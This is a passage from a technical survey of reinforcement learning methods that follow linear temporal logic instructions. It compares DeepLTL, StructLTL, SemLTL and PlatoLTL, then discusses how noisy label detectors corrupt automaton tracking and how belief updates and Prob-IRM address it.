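1. List the reach-avoid sequences from the current automaton state.
2. Pick the sequence with the highest value in the current environment state.
3. Follow the policy for that sequence until the automaton changes state.

The sequences are infinite, so the network receives a version that repeats the cycle a fixed number of times. DeepLTL also relaxes the avoid sets, because some unplanned moves of the automaton do no harm. A label stays in the avoid set only if the move it causes would lower the estimated value by at least a threshold (0.4 in the experiments).

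An epsilon-jump is a separate step in the sequence. The policy gets the extra action only when the chosen sequence begins with a jump. The value function therefore determines which jump to make, while the policy determines when to make it.

Evaluating each sequence separately can miss the best policy, as the running example shows. For FG a or FG b, the two sequences are to jump to q1 and keep a, or to jump to q2 and keep b. Leaving discounting aside, a perfectly trained policy completes the first with probability 0.8, by taking "try", and the second with probability 0.3, by taking "go". DeepLTL picks the first, but the best policy takes "go", waits to see where it lands and gets 0.9. More training can't fix this, because no single sequence includes both outcomes of "go". The problem doesn't arise for F (a or b), where both labels cause the same automaton move and so belong to the same reach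 set.

### Why DeepLTL discounts every step

Eventual discounting gives a policy no reason to hurry. Jackermeier and Abate therefore discount every step, although this can lower the satisfaction probability.

The discount factor determines how much this can lower the probability. Suppose a direct route reaches a with probability 0.9, and a detour always reaches it but takes k steps longer. With discount factor g, the detour has the higher return only if g^k is greater than 0.9. The experiments used 0.94 in a small grid world, 0.98 in a plane with overlapping regions and 0.998 in a robot simulation, so the detour can add at most 1, 5 or 52 steps, respectively. If the direct route fails by touching a forbidden label, the training penalty lowers that route's return, and the limits rise to about 3, 11 and 111 steps.

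Jackermeier and Abate also outline, but haven't tested, a version with eventual discounting. It marks the accepting steps in each sequence and trains on sequences from a known distribution of formulas.

### How well DeepLTL follows new formulas

The experiments used three environments:

- LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with twelve letters, each in two random places.
- ZoneEnv is a walled plane where a simulated robot steers between coloured zones, which it senses with lidar.
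- FlatWorld is a plane whose coloured regions overlap, so several propositions can hold at once.

Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with two earlier methods. LTL2Action feeds the formula's syntax tree to a neural network and rewrites the formula after each label. GCRL-LTL trains a policy to reach single propositions and plans a route through the automaton. After 15 million training steps, these were the lowest and highest success rates on formulas that a finite run can satisfy:

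| Environment | Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 5 | 0.41–0.79 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| ZoneEnv | 6 | 0.14–0.93 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.90–0.98 |
| FlatWorld | 5 | 0.07–1.00 | 0.00–0.82 | 0.86–1.00 |

DeepLTL had the highest success rate, or tied for it, on all 16 formulas and needed the fewest steps on 13. On the other three, the faster method succeeded less often. The step counts cover only successful runs, so a method that succeeds only in easy layouts can look fast. For example, LTL2Action averaged 32 steps on a formula that it satisfied in 7% of episodes.

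One test shows why the choice of sequence should depend on the environment state. The robot had to reach green or yellow before touching blue, and also visit magenta, in a layout where green was the dangerous choice. GCRL-LTL chose green without accounting for blue and succeeded in 9.2% of episodes. LTL2Action succeeded in 50.2% and DeepLTL in 79.6%. The experimenters designed the layout to expose this weakness, so the gap is weak evidence about typical layouts.

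The policy also worked on longer tasks than it had trained on. Training sequences in LetterWorld had at most three steps, but DeepLTL reached twelve letters in a given order in 98% of episodes. On six-step tasks with something to avoid at each step, it succeeded in 95% of episodes, compared with 62% for GCRL-LTL and 13% for LTL2Action.

### Labels with many propositions

A reach set in DeepLTL is a list of labels. If n propositions can hold in any combination, there are 2^n labels, and the list does not represent what its members have in common. StructLTL, the method in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, replaces the list with a shortest equivalent Boolean formula. With propositions a, b, c and d, the labels {a}, {a,b}, {a,d} and {a,b,d} become "a and not c". The network encodes the formula from its parts, so what it has learned about a and b helps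 it with "a and b". An attention mechanism lets later subgoals influence how the policy approaches the current one.

A policy needs to consider later subgoals when an early choice can make them impossible. In a variant of ZoneEnv, all green zones vanish once the robot enters a purple one. On three tasks that required foresight, StructLTL succeeded in 92–94% of episodes and DeepLTL in 78–89%. GenZ-LTL, which pursues one subgoal at a time, succeeded in 49–65%, though its successful episodes often took fewer steps.

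In a simulated warehouse, a robot can be in region A while carrying both a crate and a vase, so three propositions are true at once. On the five tasks with the most complex combinations, StructLTL succeeded in 84–97% of episodes and DeepLTL in 52–67%. DeepLTL did better on one other warehouse task, with 88% against StructLTL's 80%. The clearest evidence for the Boolean encoding comes from combinations that were new to the policy. After training with at most two propositions joined by "and", StructLTL succeeded in 77–97% of episodes on tasks that joined three, and DeepLTL in 4–78%.

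### Automata too large to search

DeepLTL and StructLTL both need the whole automaton and a list of its accepting paths before the robot can move. Abate and colleagues avoid this with SemLTL, which constructs automaton states only when the run reaches them. Their translation from LTL attaches formulas to each state. The rest of the trace must satisfy the main formula. In recurring tasks, the main formula never changes, so a second formula tracks the current round.

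SemLTL turns these formulas into numbers. One of these numbers, trueness, is the share of true/false assignments to a formula's temporal parts that make the whole formula true, treating the parts as independent. "F r and FG y" has two such parts, and only one of the four assignments works, so its trueness is 0.25. After a letter with r, only FG y remains, with trueness 0.5. The description of the automaton state therefore includes the changes in trueness, +0.25 for r and 0 for y, indicating that the policy should look for r first. The measure is crude, since "F r and G not r" also gets 0.25 although no trace satisfies it.

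Trueness covers only the next letter, so SemLTL adds a measure of which propositions will matter afterwards. In one test, a robot had to fetch a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, and one-way conveyor belts forced it to choose a room before picking up the parcel. The robot could succeed only half the time without the second measure, but adding it made the policy optimal.

These are some of the success rates on families of larger formulas, where "timeout" means that the method hadn't produced its first action after 600 seconds:

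| Task family | Automaton states | States SemLTL built | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, a new thing to avoid at each step | 233 | 5.4 | 0.57 | timeout | 0.99 |
| LetterWorld, one thing to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 6.8 | 0.12 | timeout | 0.91 |
| ZoneEnv, a new thing to avoid at each step | 83 | 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ZoneEnv, one thing to avoid throughout | 1,162 | 6.7 | 0.39 | timeout | 0.79 |
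| ZoneEnv, eight rules of the form "after t, respond" | 107 | 3.0 | 0.74 | timeout | 0.98 |

DeepLTL handled an automaton with 83 states but timed out on one with 107. The number of paths through the automaton matters more than the number of states, and can grow much faster. On formulas that a finite run can satisfy, DeepLTL did about as well as SemLTL or slightly better wherever it could finish its search. On infinite-horizon formulas, SemLTL averaged more visits to accepting states in every family that DeepLTL could handle. The gap was widest for ZoneEnv tasks that end with staying in one zone, where SemLTL averaged 2,503 visits and DeepLTL averaged 914.

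SemLTL also treats jumps differently. Its network scores the current automaton state and the target of every available jump, then converts the scores to probabilities. If the current state is selected, the policy takes an environment action. Because the policy learns from the automaton state and not from one path through the automaton, it could in principle learn to take "go" for FG a or FG b in the running example. It still discounts every step, so, like DeepLTL, it favours speed.

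### Propositions with parameters

A robot arm may have to move a cube to any point in space, and a separate proposition for each point would require infinitely many propositions. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses predicates such as pos(x,y,z), which become ordinary propositions once the formula specifies the values of x, y and z. A small network for each predicate turns these values directly into part of the task description. The rest of the system is StructLTL.

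Their second addition deals with exploration. An untrained arm almost never grasps the right cube and carries it to the right place by accident, so it never sees a reward. Cloete and colleagues therefore define a function Φ that measures how close the robot is to its next subgoal, and add

g · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(initial state), which is the same for every policy. The policy with the highest return therefore stays the same, even if Φ is a poor guide.

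A poor guide can still slow down learning. For "hold the cube and be at the target", scoring the arm by whichever part is further from completion draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target, where it achieves neither. PlatoLTL lets the designer mark "hold" as a property that persists once achieved, so Φ measures the distance to the cube until the arm has grasped it, and then the distance to the target.

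With the shaped reward, success rates for the arm rose from near zero to 75.7–97.1%. Success rates for two drones that had to be at given points at the same time reached 84.4–96.2%. The shaping made little difference for a walking robot on a plane, where the new task description alone gave success rates of 94.9–99.7%.

### Scoring endless tasks on finite episodes

No finite episode can show whether GF a or FG a holds, and a model checker can't handle most of these environments because they are too large or are continuous. For recurring tasks, the experimenters therefore count visits to accepting states, but this count can rank policies in the wrong order, as in the corridor.

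For tasks of the form FG a, Jackermeier and Abate count how long the robot stays in the target zone after its jump. On "eventually stay in blue", DeepLTL averaged 563 steps and GCRL-LTL 266. GCRL-LTL has no jump action, so Jackermeier and Abate made it jump when it first entered the zone. Jumping too early may therefore explain part of the gap.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* reports the number of accepting cycles completed in 1,000 steps. On a patrol task, a cycle is a full round, and a good policy may complete three or four. On a task that requires staying somewhere, every step in the accepting state is a cycle, and scores reach several hundred. An average score of 650 on such a task could mean that every run settled after 350 steps and stayed, in which case the satisfaction probability could be 1. It could also mean that 65% of the runs settled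 at once and the others never did, which suggests a probability of 0.65. Reporting the share of runs still in the target zone at the end would help distinguish these cases.

### How one wrong label lasts

All the methods above assume that the labelling function is known and correct. A real robot gets its labels from a detector, such as a collision sensor or a camera with image-recognition software, and detectors make mistakes.

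Consider G (not hit), where the automaton moves from "safe" to "failed" at the first hit and can't return. If the detector has a false alarm rate of 1% per step, independently of earlier steps, the probability of at least one false alarm within 100 steps is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

In 63% of such runs, the tracked automaton is in the "failed" state although the robot has hit nothing. The error lasts for the rest of the run. Every action in that state has a value of 0, so the values no longer favour actions that avoid real collisions.

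Long-run formulas are even more sensitive, because any constant error rate produces infinitely many errors over an infinite run. If a detector sometimes misses a, then under FG a any jump is followed by a missed a with probability 1, and the automaton enters the sink even if the robot never leaves zone a. If the detector sometimes falsely reports a, then under GF a the tracked run is accepting with probability 1 even if the robot never goes near a. In both cases every policy has the same acceptance probability, so a learner that maximises it learns nothing about the task.

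Random labels differ from wrong ones because the robot still observes them correctly. In 2019, Hasanbeig and colleagues studied environments where each state has a probability for each label, and the robot sees which label holds at each visit. For example, a room's label is random if a person walks in and out of it. The product then needs only one more factor: the probability of moving from (s,q) to (s',q') is P(s,a,s') multiplied by the probability that s produces a label that moves the automaton from q to q'. The robot always tracks the automaton state correctly, so the product is still an MDP.

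A label that really changes and a detector that makes errors can produce identical data. Suppose a robot stays in s1 forever and its records show {a} at 90% of the steps and ∅ at the rest. The trace violates FG a if a really comes and goes, but satisfies it if a always holds and the detector misses it 10% of the time. To tell which is true, the designer has to know how the detector fails.

### Products with a hidden automaton state

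When the robot misreads labels, it no longer knows the automaton's state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reward machines, which are automata that output a reward at each move. It proves that the task is equivalent to a partially observable MDP (POMDP) whose states are pairs of an environment state and a machine state. A policy in a POMDP sees observations that depend on the state but not the state itself, so an optimal policy may need the whole history of observations. No algorithm can decide in general whether some policy achieves a given satisfaction probability, even when the task is only to reach a target.

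The practical substitute is a belief, which gives each automaton state a probability. If the detector reports a probability p(σ) for each label σ, a natural update is

new belief in q' = sum of (old belief in q) · p(σ), over all q and σ with δ(q,σ) = q'.

For G (not hit), suppose a real hit occurs in one step out of 1,000, and the detector is right 99% of the time whether or not there is a hit. By Bayes' rule, an alarm means a real hit with a probability of only about 9%, so one alarm raises the belief in "failed" to about 9%. An ordinary tracker would move to "failed" at the first alarm, which happens within 100 steps in about 67% of runs. If hits and errors are independent from step to step, only 9.5% of runs have a real hit within 100 steps, and the average belief in "failed" after 100 steps is also 9.5%.

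### Errors that repeat

The update treats each reading as evidence about a separate event. Li and colleagues show how this fails with a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't distinguish gold from pyrite, and it believes with probability 0.3 that a certain cell contains gold. After k digs in that cell, the update gives a probability of 1 − 0.7^k that the robot has gold, which is 0.3 for one dig, 0.51 for two and 0.97 for ten. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so the correct probability is 0.3 after any number of digs.

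In the experiments, the robot with this update dug repeatedly in the same place before going to the depot. A simpler robot, which treated anything above 50% as certain, did worse. It dug up pyrite from a cell to which it had assigned a 60% chance of being gold, and delivered the pyrite.

A belief over machine states isn't always enough for the policy either. Two robots in the same place can have dug in different cells and both believe with probability 0.3 that they have gold. The best place to dig next is different for each robot, so the policy also needs to remember where the robot has been. Li and colleagues therefore give the policy the history as well as the belief.

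Their best method, temporal dependency modelling, trains a recurrent network to predict the machine's state directly from the history. The network can learn that repeated readings of one cell count only once. It trained on 2,000 episodes per environment, for which the experimenters supplied the true machine states. They compared the methods in three larger environments:

- In a traffic simulation, a car with only a forward-facing camera had to fetch a package without running a red light. The method that rounds its beliefs learned to reverse through the junction. It couldn't see the light, and since red was less than 50% likely, it recorded no violation. Both methods that kept probabilities waited for green.
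- In a house with three chores, each already done with probability 1/3, the independent update made the robot more and more confident that the work was finished while it stood outside the kitchen. It often never went in.
- In a task where a robot had to touch pillars of named colours, all three methods learned good policies. The robot could move closer to a pillar until the reading was clear.

In every environment, temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as an agent with the true labels. A recurrent policy that had to work out the task without the machine made little progress. All these agents received the true rewards during training, which therefore still required correct labels.

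The recurrent predictor has a drawback for multi-task policies because it predicts the states of one particular machine, so each new formula needs a new predictor and new training data. The independent update works with any automaton, and a general image model can serve as its detector. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the colour of a cell in the traffic simulation, the update tracked the task almost as accurately as it did with a purpose-built detector. But the independent update is less reliable than the recurrent predictor when errors repeat, and no method in these papers handles both repeated errors and new formulas.

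### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Sometimes nobody has written down the task as a formula or a machine, and the robot has to infer it from which episodes succeed. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method for this that allows for unreliable detectors.

Their worked example is an office with 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The robot must get coffee and take it to an office. Its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, but since coffee is rare, a detection means real coffee with a probability of only

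(0.99 · 2) / (0.99 · 2 + 0.01 · 106) ≈ 0.65.

After the first detection, the belief is about 0.65 that the robot has coffee and 0.35 that it doesn't.

Prob-IRM uses the independent update, so it can't correct an earlier mistake. Suppose the robot stays in the cell for another step and the sensor finds nothing. If the sensor's errors are independent, the two readings cancel, and the probability of coffee should return to 2/108, or about 0.02. The update leaves it at 0.65, because a later reading without coffee can't move the machine back from "has coffee".

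Prob-IRM turns each noisy record into several ordinary traces by sampling whether each proposition holds, using its estimated probability. A logic-based learner then looks for a small machine that classifies most of these traces correctly. Each misclassified trace adds a penalty, which is higher for traces sampled more often, so the learner can misclassify a few unlikely ones to keep the machine simple. If labels were noise-free, one contradictory episode would be enough to reject a machine. Because they are noisy, Parac and colleagues compare the final belief with the actual outcome of each episode and relearn the machine only when the average mismatch exceeds a threshold.

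This comparison requires knowing for certain, for example from a human supervisor, whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither. But Prob-IRM's rewards come from changes in the belief, so a policy could earn some of them by collecting false detections. In tests with several levels of noise, Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with a handcrafted machine and better than a recurrent policy without one.
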